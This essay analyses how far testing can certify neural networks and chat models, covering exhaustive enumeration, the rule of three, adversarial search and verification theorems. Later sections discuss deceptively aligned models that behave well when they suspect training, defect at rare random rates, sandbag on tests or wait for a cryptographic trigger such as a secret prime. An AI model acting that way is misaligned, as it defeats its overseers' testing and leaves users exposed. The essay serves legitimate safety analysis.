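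Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing capacity of the stock of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, exhaustive testing could cover 1.4 more binary inputs each year, or one more token every 12 years. Part of the past growth came from using shorter numbers, but according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), there is little or no room to go below the 8-bit and 4-bit formats now common.

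If computing capacity kept growing exponentially, it would eventually be enough to test every input in any fixed domain. At 2.6-fold growth a year, it would take about 1,160 years until one year of computing covered every prompt of 100 tokens. If the conjecture is right, Bremermann's limit rules this out, because at that pace the world's chips would reach the maximum rate for a computer with the Earth's mass in about 125 years. Cost already prevents anyone from testing every prompt as long as a short sentence, and Bremermann's limit implies that waiting for better hardware will not help.

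### Domains small enough to test completely

Some useful claims cover so few inputs that a tester can check every one. A chat model with a vocabulary of 100,000 has 100,000 one-token prompts, and an H100 at peak speed could run the 50-billion-weight model on all of them in 5 seconds. All the two-token prompts would take six days. A tester could also take one prompt of 1,000 tokens and try every possible replacement for each token, one token at a time. That makes 10^8 variants, which a thousand H100s could run in about an hour and a half. The result could prove that no single-token replacement in this prompt makes "Sure" the most likely first word of the answer. The proof would not cover replacing two tokens, which allows about 5 × 10^15 variants.

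Toy models can have few enough possible inputs to test every one. A transformer that picks the largest of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, has about 17 million inputs.

In ordinary software, a function of one 32-bit number has 2^32 possible inputs, about 4.3 billion. A comment in Oil Shell's *float test.cc*, part of the test code for a command-line program, recommends testing all of them and reports that this took 12 minutes on a single thread. At that speed, testing a function of two such numbers would take 98,000 years. A single 64-bit number has as many possible values. In an exchange on the mailing list of the Boost software project, to which Watanabe (2015) contributed, Paul Bristow estimated that testing all of them would take about 50 years, which assumes a much faster test of about 12 billion values per second.

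The most practical example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that Jia and Rinard studied. Its designers calculated the best advice for a large grid of situations, but the table took up two gigabytes, too much to store on board an aircraft. Other researchers had trained 45 small networks, totalling 2.4 megabytes, to approximate it. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice, such as "weak left" and "strong right".

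These five numbers can vary continuously, so it is impossible to list every possible value. Jia and Rinard therefore placed a rounding step q in front of the network f, so that the aircraft uses f(q(x)) instead of f(x). The step rounds each measurement to the nearest value on the original grid, which has 32 distances, 41 values for each angle and 4 for each speed. The network can then receive only 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 different inputs.

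Running the larger network on all of them took 0.87 seconds on one processor core. One such pass can check any rule that restricts the advice in a given kind of situation, and it can check many of these rules together. For one standard rule, that a nearby intruder should trigger "strong left" even if the previous advice was "weak right", only 60 of the rounded inputs matter, and checking them took 0.002 seconds. A verifier called ReluVal, which analyses the network's internal calculations, took 171 seconds to check the same rule on the unrounded network.

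Jia and Rinard's enumeration method can also test the network on the same software and hardware that the aircraft will use. Many verifiers reason about ideal arithmetic, but real chips round their results, so a proof may not hold for the program that runs. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) adds that the method only has to run the network, so it works for any architecture or type of layer.

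The rounding leaves 41 evenly spaced angles around a full circle, 9 degrees apart, so the network can treat two aircraft on noticeably different headings as identical. Jia and Rinard argue that this is acceptable because the original table gave effective advice in earlier simulations that used the same kind of rounding. Making the grid finer by doubling the number of values for all five inputs multiplies the work by 32. One doubling would raise the time to about 28 seconds, and ten would raise it to some 30 million years on the same core.

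A table in which every answer is correct also doesn't show that a whole flight is safe. Each piece of advice changes where the aircraft goes and therefore the network's next input, and a series of decisions that look reasonable can still end in a collision. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* extends the rounding method to this loop of advice and movement, and finds that the compressed early prototype is unsafe.

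### What enlarges the domain of a deployed model

The input to a deployed chat model is everything it reads before it answers, including earlier messages in the conversation, so the user's latest message may be a small part of it. Ten user messages of 50 tokens each contain 500 tokens that the user can choose, which allows 10^2500 conversations. The model's own replies add nothing to this count if the software always picks the most probable token, because the text before each reply then determines it. They add to the count if the user can edit them, as some programming interfaces allow.

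Random sampling also enlarges the domain if the random seed counts as part of the input. A 64-bit seed multiplies the number of cases by 1.8 × 10^19, about as much as adding four more tokens. Testing with probabilities instead of random samples may require summing them over a vast number of possible answers.

Tools have a larger effect. A model that searches the web might read a page of 2,000 tokens, and there are 10^10,000 possible pages of that length. The company that runs the model doesn't control the page's contents, which an attacker may have written. The same applies to emails, uploaded files and the output of other programs. If a developer tests the model only on what users type, the results apply to a much smaller set of inputs than the model can receive.

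### What shrinks it

The surest way to shrink the domain is to restrict what the system accepts. Suppose a bank replaces the text box with three menus of 40 options each and inserts the choices into a fixed prompt. This allows 64,000 possible prompts. If a fixed program generates each 1,000-token answer without random sampling, an H100 at peak speed could produce all of them in about an hour. The deployed software has to enforce the restriction, because asking users to keep to certain topics does not remove any inputs from the domain. Restricting inputs this way also makes a chat model much less useful.

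Coarser rounding works well when there are few inputs, as in the collision-avoidance system, but poorly for images. Reducing a 28 × 28 image from 256 shades to pure black and white cuts the number of possible images from 10^1888 to 10^236, still far above the limit. If a network needs as little computation per input as the larger collision-avoidance network, the world's AI chips could test it on every 9 × 9 black-and-white image in a year, but not on every 10 × 10 one.

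Some inputs are equivalent, meaning that the system is certain to treat them alike. One test covers all of them. If the software turns all text into lower case before the model reads it, the tester can ignore capital letters. If a network provably ignores the order of its inputs, a list of ten different tokens needs one test instead of 3.6 million. Even that saving would be cancelled by making the input about 1.3 tokens longer. The equivalence also has to hold for the network itself, because two phrasings of a question may mean the same to a reader, yet the model may refuse one and answer the other.

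Nearly all of these 10^(5n) prompts are gibberish, and a tester could leave them out. If only 10 of the 100,000 tokens are plausible at each point in a prompt, there are 10^n plausible prompts of n tokens, and their number passes Bremermann's limit at 94 tokens, or about 70 words. The world's AI chips could test the 50-billion-weight model on every plausible 19-token prompt in a year. Leaving out the gibberish therefore allows longer prompts to be tested, but not a full paragraph. It also weakens the claim a tester can make, because a user can type gibberish, and some known attacks on chat models add a string of apparently meaningless characters to a harmful request.

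## What a finite set of black-box tests can establish

The first section showed that a single untested input can hide a failure. An adversary argument shows that this is true even when the tester uses earlier answers to choose later inputs. In this argument, an opponent chooses the function during the test and always answers "safe". As long as one input remains untested, the opponent can still choose a function that fails on it. Proving that a completely unknown function is safe on all N of its inputs therefore takes N tests, however the tester chooses them.

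Random testing is very unlikely to find a sufficiently rare failure. If a model fails on just one of 10^95 prompts and the tester has no idea which, 10^20 random tests will find it with a probability of 10^−75.

A program that runs for a long time can also fail after a test has ended. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), which concerns checks on AI agents, describes a program that counts down from a number d and performs a forbidden operation at step 2d + 3. A test that stops after 1,000 steps misses the operation if d is 499 or more. Another program returns 0 within three steps on every input except one, on which it runs forever. No finite set of test inputs is sure to include that input.

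The opponent wins these games only because the rules allow any function. If the tester knows that the function is a polynomial of degree at most d, then d + 1 tests determine it at every input. Two such polynomials that agree at d + 1 points must be identical, because their difference also has degree at most d, and a non-zero polynomial of degree at most d has at most d roots. Four tests are therefore enough for a cubic. If the degree might be 4, the tester needs a fifth test, because the product (x − x1)(x − x2)(x − x3)(x − x4) is zero at the first four tested points, and the opponent can add any constant multiple of it to the cubic without changing those results.

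### The price of one more gate

For threshold circuits, resolving a similarly small doubt can take far more than one extra test. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis call a set of labelled examples a certificate if every function in the assumed class that fits the examples agrees with the true function everywhere.

Every finite class contains at least one function with a small certificate. You can find one by picking an input on which the remaining functions disagree, keeping the smaller group, and repeating until one function is left. Each step removes at least half of the remaining functions, so a class of a million functions has a member that 20 examples can identify.

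Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also give an explicit case, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its n input bits is 1 or when all of them are. Two threshold gates can compute it. If a circuit is known to have at most two gates, a tester can prove that it computes this function on the whole domain by checking only the inputs that contain zero, one, two, n − 1 or n ones. There are n(n − 1)/2 + 2n + 2 of these. For 309 bits that is 48,206 inputs, which a laptop could check in a moment. The whole domain has more than 10^93 members, too many for Bremermann's Earth-sized computer to check.

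If the circuit might have three gates, the same function needs all 2^309 examples, because the third gate can switch on for a single chosen pattern. It counts the input's ones in the places where the pattern has ones, subtracts those in the places where the pattern has zeros, and switches on only if the result equals the number of ones in the pattern, which requires an exact match. The output gate gives this signal more weight than all its other inputs combined, so the signal decides the output.

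The extra attention head in the transformer version detects its pattern differently, by scoring each position in the input. A position scores 2 if it differs from the pattern and 1 if it matches, and the head reads only from the highest-scoring positions. If any position differs, the head reads only from mismatches, so it reports the pattern only when every position matches. Ordinary chat models use a softer kind of attention that reads a little from every position, so the theorem does not directly apply to them.

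Even if the number of permitted mistakes grows polynomially with n, certificates still have to be exponentially large. Permitting a fixed fraction of mistakes reduces them to polynomial size, but with 309 binary inputs, one mistake per million allows 10^87 failing inputs.

These theorems concern the functions that a circuit or transformer could compute. Training may never produce most of them. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether the biases of training make certification easier in practice.

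### Trained networks that passed their checks

Experiments by Back de Luca and Fountoulakis give some evidence on what a finite set of black-box tests can establish. Each network received two n-bit binary numbers and a proposed sum, and had to decide whether the sum was correct. They trained small transformers, each with about 205,000 weights, using extra feedback on the intermediate steps of the addition. They continued until, for each of three values of n, they had 150 models that made no errors on two fixed checks. One check used training data and the other used separate validation data. For 10-bit and 12-bit numbers, each check covered 20,000 pairs of numbers, and each pair appeared with the correct sum and with every version of that sum that had one wrong bit. They then tested the accepted models on held-back pairs.

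| Bits per number | Held-out examples | Models with errors, out of 150 | Median errors per faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 163,840 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 |

No two of the ten faulty 10-bit models made the same mistake on the held-out data. Ten examples, one per model, would expose them all, but only someone who already knew the mistakes could choose those ten. A tester who sampled at random would need 3,010,601 of the 3,145,728 examples for a 95 percent chance of catching every faulty model. The sample must be this large mainly because one model fails on a single example, which a random sample of half the examples has only a 50 percent chance of including.

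A better guess about where errors lie helps somewhat. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis kept only the correct sums and those with an error in one of the three highest bits. For 10-bit numbers, this cut the pool to a third of its size and retained 90 percent of the distinct error locations. But for 12-bit numbers, one faulty model made no errors in the smaller pool.

Nobody planted these errors, so hard-to-find failures also occur outside circuits that a theorist has built to deceive. However, the networks are tiny, and testing the 10-bit models on every possible input would be feasible, since two 10-bit numbers and an 11-bit sum have only 2^31 combinations, about 2 billion.

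### Agarwal's trilemma

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) draws a broader conclusion about procedures that certify a system as aligned, meaning that the system meets some standard of behaviour over its entire input domain. Ideally, such a procedure would be sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it certifies every aligned system) and tractable (its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system). Agarwal argues that a procedure can have any two of these properties but not all three. Approving every system, for example, is complete and tractable but not sound.

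One of the two theorems behind this trilemma is a form of the adversary argument. A tractable verifier can make only finitely many queries. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of queries, some aligned system and some misaligned system give identical answers, so the verifier must reach the same verdict on both. If it is sound, it rejects both, so it is incomplete.

This proof works only for verifiers that test only a system's outputs. Agarwal's definition also covers verifiers that read the system's parameters, because it gives the verifier the system itself. In the paper's example, a system with parameter θ takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, and Agarwal concludes that no verifier can distinguish them without querying an input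 in that range. But a verifier that reads θ can compare it with 0.05, which is sound, complete and fast.

In this example, even a black-box tester can settle every case except θ = 0.05 with one query at x = 0.05, where the output is 1 exactly when θ is below 0.05. If the computer stores numbers with finite precision, a second query at the next representable number above 0.05 settles the remaining case. Agarwal derives a minimum share of aligned systems that a black-box verifier must reject, but the derivation lets an opponent choose the boundary between aligned and misaligned after seeing the queries. A real tester would know the boundary beforehand.

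The second theorem is about computation, and it does cover verifiers that read the weights. For ReLU networks, it relies on a proof by Katz and colleagues that checking even simple properties is NP-complete, so no method can check them in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP. Some networks can still be verified in practice. For example, Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks.

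Agarwal applies Rice's theorem to systems that can carry out any computation given unlimited memory. Under this theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property. Agarwal concedes that this argument does not apply to deployed language models, because their context windows and numerical precision are finite. Exhaustive testing would in principle show whether such a model has the property, so the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

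Agarwal also offers an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs. A fast, approximate verifier could certify the desired property on up to 49 percent of the intended region, but not all. This is weak support for a general impossibility, because 32 ReLUs in one layer can cut a plane into at most 529 pieces and the network is linear on each, so a program could check every piece exactly.

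The trilemma is therefore most convincing when the tester sees only outputs and knows little about the function. The first theorem does not apply to a white-box proof, though such a proof may still take too long.

### Bounding how often a network fails

Claims about how often a network fails need far less evidence. Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from a distribution on which the network fails with probability p. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)^n, which equals 5 percent when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this value of p is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. If the failure rate were above 3/n, all n tests would pass less than 5 percent of the time. If they do all pass, the tester can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate on that distribution is at most about 3/n.

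This is the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on the risks of AI agents, traces bounds of this kind to Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a study has suffered a particular complication. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) mentions the rule's use in emergency medicine and the danger of assuming that an event has zero probability because it has not yet occurred.

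The bound on the failure rate does not depend on the size of the domain. If 3,000 random tests produce no failures, the bound is 1 in 1,000, whether the domain has a million inputs or 10^5,000,000. This is because each random test hits a failing input with probability p, no matter how many failing inputs make up that probability. Bremermann's limit therefore does not prevent testers from bounding the failure rate, even for prompts of a million tokens. In a domain that large, however, even a low failure rate can leave a vast number of failing prompts.

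The addition experiment illustrates both sides. Passing 20,000 validation pairs suggests an error rate below 3/20,000, or 1.5 × 10^−4 per pair. The worst 10-bit model made 29 errors on 262,144 held-out pairs, a rate of at most 1.1 × 10^−4, so the bound was correct and the model was still faulty. (Strictly, the rule gives no guarantee here, because the researchers rechecked each model every 500 training steps until it passed, and a model with many attempts can pass by luck.)

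Kaur uses the same evidence to compare pairs of possible failure rates. A run of 520 harmless answers is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 1 in 2,000 as at 1 in 1,000, so it barely helps distinguish the two. For rates of 1 in 200 and 1 in 100, the ratio is about 14. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but too small by several orders of magnitude for rare, catastrophic ones.

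Katz and colleagues report that earlier certification work on an aircraft collision avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which they consider insufficient to prove that its networks have no faulty behaviours. If all the encounters passed and were a random sample of real ones, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 2 × 10^−6 per encounter. Katz and colleagues don't state that either condition held. A bound of 10^−9 would require 3 billion such encounters, 2,000 times as many.

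### Ultra-high reliability

Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft must have fewer than 10^−9 failures per hour. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in 30 years.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how much testing it would take to show such reliability. Software does not wear out, so a program either handles a given input correctly or doesn't, but its failures look random because the inputs arrive unpredictably. A flight-control program that reads ten inputs per second handles 360,000 of them in a ten-hour mission. For the chance of failure to stay below 10^−9 per mission, the failure rate per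 input has to be below 2.8 × 10^−15. A single copy that just met this target would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten it enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose failure rate fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. At that trend, the program would reach the target failure rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. They found one exception, a system that rarely receives inputs in use but that engineers can test quickly. With one input per day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time drops to 1.3 years.

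Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by calculating how confident a tester should be after a run without failures. They assume a particular mathematical representation of ignorance about the failure rate. After t0 hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is t0/(t0 + t). A program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours therefore has a 99 percent chance of lasting ten more, but only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To expect an even chance of 10^9 further hours, the tester would have to watch 10^9 hours of perfect running, or about 114,000 years. A tester who can run the program for only 1,000 hours, but wants to be able to expect an even chance of a million more, must have nearly all of that confidence before the test begins. It must come from other evidence, such as a proof about the program or, for a neural network, an estimate from its weights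 of a probability too small to sample.

Computers have since become much faster, and small neural networks are quick to run. Jia and Rinard's larger network processes about a million inputs per second on one core. At that speed, 10,000 cores would need about 30 hours to run the 10^15 tests that the rule of three requires for Butler and Finelli's flight program. Chat models are slower, but the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could produce 20 million answers per second, or 3 billion in two and a half minutes.

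Judging the outputs correctly may now be harder than running the tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that cheap simulation makes very long tests feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment and the "oracle", whatever decides if an output is correct, then limit the confidence a tester can have. If the oracle recognises only a fraction s of failures, n tests with no reported failures give an upper bound of 3/(sn) on the true failure rate instead of 3/n, so an oracle that catches half of the failures doubles the bound. If it never recognises a certain kind of failure, no number of tests can bound the rate of that kind.

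Littlewood and Strigini add that they never proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, though others have cited them as the source of one. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Still, Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses in support of very low accident probabilities are often wrong.

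The same target is now used in discussions of AI safety. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities it would need to deceive its developers. The reviewers write that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities around 10^−9, and that no known method demonstrates this by black-box testing alone. They say this partly because they doubt the assumptions behind the statistics, and extra computing power does not remove that doubt.

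### When the bound no longer applies

The rule of three applies to one fixed network and one distribution of inputs. If a developer retrains the network to remove a failure, the tests the old version passed do not count towards a bound for the new one. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary bug fixes, which can make a program worse by any amount.

A change in the inputs can be just as damaging. Suppose one test prompt in 10 million contains a certain string, and a chat model fails on every prompt that contains it. Three million random tests have a 74 percent chance of missing the string. The tester then correctly reports a failure rate below 10^−6. If a popular app later starts adding the string to every prompt it sends, all of its users' prompts fail.

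A tester can extend the bound to new conditions only by limiting how much they differ from the test conditions. If no input becomes more than c times as likely as it was in the test, the failure rate grows by a factor of at most c. In the example, the string became 10 million times as likely. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that when some situations almost never occur in testing but do arise in deployment, no black-box method can guarantee that the error in its risk estimate will be below a certain floor, even if the tester adapts each query to earlier answers.

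The model may also notice that it is being tested. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, even a little strategic awareness would give a model both a reason and the ability to underperform on tests for that awareness. The test inputs could then match real ones in every respect the tester thought of, but the results would not carry over to real use, because the model would respond to whatever gave the test away.

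An attacker changes the distribution of prompts on purpose, and one who already knows a failing prompt can send it every time. If one prompt in a million fails, even an attacker who knows nothing about the model and draws prompts at random from the test distribution has a 63 percent chance of success within a million attempts. Attackers rarely need to search at random, because each of the model's answers can help them choose the next prompt.

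## Directed search for failures and the inputs it misses

A search that learns from each result can find failures that random testing would almost certainly miss, so the number of possible inputs is a poor measure of how hard a failure is to find.

Image classifiers are the clearest example of directed search. A tester starts with a photograph that the network classifies correctly and looks for a nearly identical image that it gets wrong. The tester cannot try them all, because a 32 × 32 colour image has about 10^3780 neighbours within 8 brightness levels. But a tester who can read the weights can calculate the gradient, which gives how much a small increase in each of the 3,072 brightness values would raise or lower the network's error. This takes about as much computation as two or three ordinary runs. The tester changes every value slightly in the direction that raises the error, recalculates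 the gradient and repeats.

A simplified classifier shows why this works so well. Suppose its error is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values, and the weights all have the same size w but can be positive or negative. The gradient is then the list of weights. If the tester raises every value with a positive weight by 8 levels and lowers the others by 8, the error grows by 8 × 3,072 × w, or 24,576w, which is the largest increase possible in the neighbourhood. One calculation therefore finds the best of 10^3780 candidates. A tester who moves each value up or down by 8 levels at random, with equal probability, typically changes the error by only about 443w. If a misclassification requires half the maximum increase, a random image of this kind reaches it with a probability of about 10^−176, so random testing would need more tests than Bremermann's limit allows.

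In a real network, unlike a weighted sum, the best direction changes along the way, so the search takes more steps. The classic study, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, used between 7 and 100 steps, according to *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023). Step counts have changed little since then. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests its networks with searches of 20, 30 and 100 steps.

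Developers can make a network harder to fool through adversarial training, which means training it on the failing inputs that a search or a red team finds. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 such networks from 2018 to 2024, all trained to recognise 32 × 32 colour images. The most robust one correctly classifies 93.6 percent of unaltered test images, but only 75.28 percent under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attack methods that may change each value by up to 8 levels. The attack therefore succeeds on about a fifth of the images that this network had classified correctly, and on about two-fifths for the average network on the list.

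### Points of stagnation

Bremermann described the weakness of directed searches in the second half of his 1962 paper, which is about evolution. He treated n yes-or-no variables as genes and used a function f to measure fitness. For a tester, f could measure how close a network comes to failing. A hill-climbing search changes one variable at a time and keeps the change if f rises. It soon reaches a setting that no single change can improve, which Bremermann called a "point of stagnation".

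Such a point can be far from the best setting. In his example with two variables, f(0,0) is 1/2, f(0,1) and f(1,0) are 0, and f(1,1) is 1. A search that starts at (0,0) stops there, because changing either variable alone lowers f. To reach the maximum at (1,1), it has to change both at once.

With n variables, an escape may require changing anywhere from 2 to n of them, and the search has no information about which ones. There are 4.7 × 10^91 ways to choose 154 of 309 variables, so the search becomes close to enumeration. Bremermann also considered flipping each variable with a small probability, often best set at 1/n. At that rate, the chance that ten particular variables out of 309 all flip in the same round is about 10^−25.

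Bremermann and a programmer, S. Salaff, tried to solve systems of linear equations by artificial evolution. With up to about ten variables and well-behaved equations, the method came close to the solution within minutes. With badly behaved equations it got stuck, usually at a different point for each start, and combining the stuck solutions produced no spectacular results. A directed search can even do worse than a random one when the direction is misleading. Bremermann mentions Friedberg's attempt to evolve a very simple computer program, which took 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have.

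Hill-climbing seems to work much better on image classifiers. Madry and colleagues took five images from each of two datasets and started gradient searches from 100,000 random points around each image. The searches ended at local maxima, where no small change raises the error further, and these all had similar errors. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) proves that a gradient search gets close to a local maximum in a polynomial number of steps, but only for untrained networks with random weights.

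None of this rules out a much higher peak that is too narrow for any of the searches to find. The spare gate in Back de Luca and Fountoulakis's circuits creates such a peak, because it affects only one input and no slope leads to that input.

### What a failed search rules out

A search can show that a network fails on a particular input, but if it finds no such input, the result mainly describes the search rather than the network. If 100,000 independent runs from random starting points find no failing input, the rule of three puts the chance that the next run finds one below 3 in 100,000, with 95 percent confidence. This bound does not apply to other search methods, which might find a failing input on the first attempt.

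AutoAttack's score of 75.28 percent means that the network provably fails on, or very near, the other 24.72 percent of the test images. It may also fail on or near some of the remaining 75.28 percent, so a stronger search could lower this score but not raise it. Computing budgets also limit the search. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) notes that a single adversarial example takes "dozens of forward and backward passes", and evaluates only a quarter of its test images to save computation.

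Madry and colleagues suggested that a network that withstands their search should withstand every attack that uses only gradients. This is a broader claim than that their own search found no failures, and they had decent evidence for it because the local maxima they found had similar loss values. But they inferred the claim from experiments, and it covers only one class of search methods.

### Failures that adversarial training can miss

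The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* applies this problem to catastrophic behaviour. The center, a non-profit research group, imagines an AI engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests an action. A red team looks for descriptions that lead to a catastrophic suggestion, such as building a doomsday device, and the developers train the assistant until those descriptions no longer lead to one. The center lists three ways the assistant could still cause a catastrophe.

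Users may try inputs that the red team never considered, or deliberately search for failures with more resources than the red team had. The center points out that people often get around the safeguards of AI systems shortly after release, so there is plenty of evidence of such deliberate searches.

The third possibility is that the assistant avoids catastrophic actions whenever it suspects that it is in training. The center calls a system deceptively aligned if it is malign but pretends to be benign. More adversarial training might not help, because the system would behave well on exactly the inputs that the red team can produce. Even a system that cannot tell training from deployment could escape detection by acting catastrophically at random with a very low probability. If that probability were one in a billion, a red team that tried 10 million inputs would have a 1 percent chance of seeing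 a catastrophic action, but about 1,000 would be expected over a trillion prompts in deployment.

A deceptive system that tries to recognise training will presumably make occasional mistakes, and a large enough search could catch one. The center worries that these mistakes may be too rare for any feasible search to find, so it wants to estimate their probability without finding an example. The worst case is a system that can predict a particular input it will meet after release. If the red team doesn't know about that input or cannot produce it, no amount of adversarial training will reveal what the system does with it.

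This is an argument about what could happen, and the center does not present a model that behaves this way. However, the first two routes do not require deception, and they are enough to show that a network can pass adversarial training and still fail.

### The inputs a model will ever receive

Bremermann's limit applies to attackers and ordinary users as well as to testers. Omohundro considers this good for security because a system that can be broken only by a brute-force search for a 500-bit key will stay secure even against a superintelligence. One might similarly argue that a prompt that makes a network fail does no harm if nobody can ever find it.

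On this view, a model only needs to behave well on the prompts it receives. If 1.2 billion people each sent it 1,000 prompts a week for a century, it would receive about 6 × 10^15 prompts, far fewer than the 10^20 possible prompts of four tokens. A claim about these 6 × 10^15 prompts would be as useful as a claim about all possible ones. Testing them all might also be feasible, since it would take about ten years at 20 million answers per second, the estimate given earlier for Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

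Nobody has a list of the inputs that users will enter. Dijkstra's users could not say in advance which multiplications they would need, and a chat model's users cannot say what they will type in 30 years. A tester could define a set that is certain to include all their prompts, but it would be far too large to test, even with gibberish excluded.

Sampling likely prompts does not solve this. For a 95 percent chance of no failure in the 6 × 10^15 prompts that the model will ever receive, the failure rate has to be below about 8 × 10^−18. By the rule of three, supporting that rate requires about 4 × 10^17 tests without a failure. That is 60 times the number of prompts, and the same chips would need about 600 years to run them.

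Like any sampled rate, this one would not cover prompts that users choose in order to cause failures. If one user in a million is an attacker, there are 1,200 attackers sending 1.2 million prompts a week, and each can build on what the others have found. Omohundro's reassurance holds only for failures that nobody can reach without brute force. Someone who already knows the failing prompt doesn't have to search for it, and an ordinary user may type it for an unrelated reason.

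Developers could instead check every answer as the model produces it. The claim then covers only the prompts that actually arrive, which nobody has to predict. The Alignment Research Center assumes that running its catastrophe detector on every output would take too many resources, and adds that blocking an output in an emergency might itself be catastrophic if there is no safe alternative. Checking every answer is sensible where it is practical and refusing is harmless, as with most chat answers, but developers must then show that the checker is reliable.

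### A trigger that is easy to recognise and hard to find

Some failing inputs may be hard for anyone to find except the person who chose them. The Alignment Research Center mentions that a deceptive system might wait for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. Factoring is a useful example of what the size of such a search means.

A model could fail only when its prompt contains one of two secret 1,024-bit prime numbers. The product of the two primes has about 2,048 bits, a common size for the public keys of RSA, an encryption method that protects much of the internet. Anyone who has the product can recognise a failing prompt with a single division, and whoever chose the primes can write one immediately. A tester who has only the product has to factor it to find such a prompt. A gradient search gets no help from near misses if the model reacts only to the exact number.

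The obvious way to factor the product is trial division, which tries possible divisors one after another. The smaller prime can be as large as the square root of the product, so there are up to 2^1024 candidates, or about 10^308. That is roughly the number of possible prompts of 61 or 62 tokens, and far beyond Bremermann's limit.

But nobody has to try the divisors one by one. To factor 8,051, trial division by primes takes 23 attempts before it reaches 83. It is quicker to notice that 8,051 is 49 less than 8,100, which makes it 90^2 − 7^2, or (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97. This shortcut works so quickly only when the two factors are close together. The number field sieve, the best method in practice for large numbers, combines a great many partial results to find two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number N. The usual estimate of its running time is

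exp(1.92 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

which gives roughly 10^35 steps for a 2,048-bit number. The count of candidates therefore overstates the difficulty by a factor of about 10^273.

Physics allows a search of 10^35 steps, but it would still take too much computation today. Factoring records rose quickly in September 2026. *New RSA number factored* (Cook 2026) reported on 3 September that Eric Lu had factored an 862-bit number. *RSA-896* (Weis 2026) then gave the factors of an 896-bit number, found on 19 September with Anthropic's model Claude. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele 2026), Weis had used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for graphics chips, and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work of 30 chips for a year.

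The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* attributes these records to faster engineering and listed 2,048-bit RSA as unbroken on 1 December 2026. It estimates that a 2,048-bit number is 3.5 × 10^10 times harder to factor than the 896-bit one. That is about 10^12 GPU-years of work, which would take twenty million comparable chips about 50,000 years. If computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year and memory kept pace, in less than 12 years there would be enough capacity to do the work in one year.

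Better algorithms could bring that date forward. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents found two ways to weaken older 1,024-bit keys but that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Shor's algorithm factors in polynomial time, but it needs a quantum computer that nobody has built yet (Newsroom America, *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears*, 2026). *Is RSA broken?* lists 21 as the largest number factored with Shor's algorithm on real hardware.

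Proven bounds on factoring have also changed much. The running time of the number field sieve rests on unproven assumptions. Until October 2026, the best proven bound for factoring a number N without random choices was about N^(1/5) steps, or 10^123 for a 2,048-bit number. A tester who relied on such bounds would have called the problem transcomputational, although a practical method needed only about 10^35 steps. Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)*, proved a bound that eventually grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of N. For any k, it allows 2^(n/k) steps for an n-bit number, multiplied by a constant that depends on k. The effect on the bound for 2,048-bit numbers is unknown without the size of these constants.

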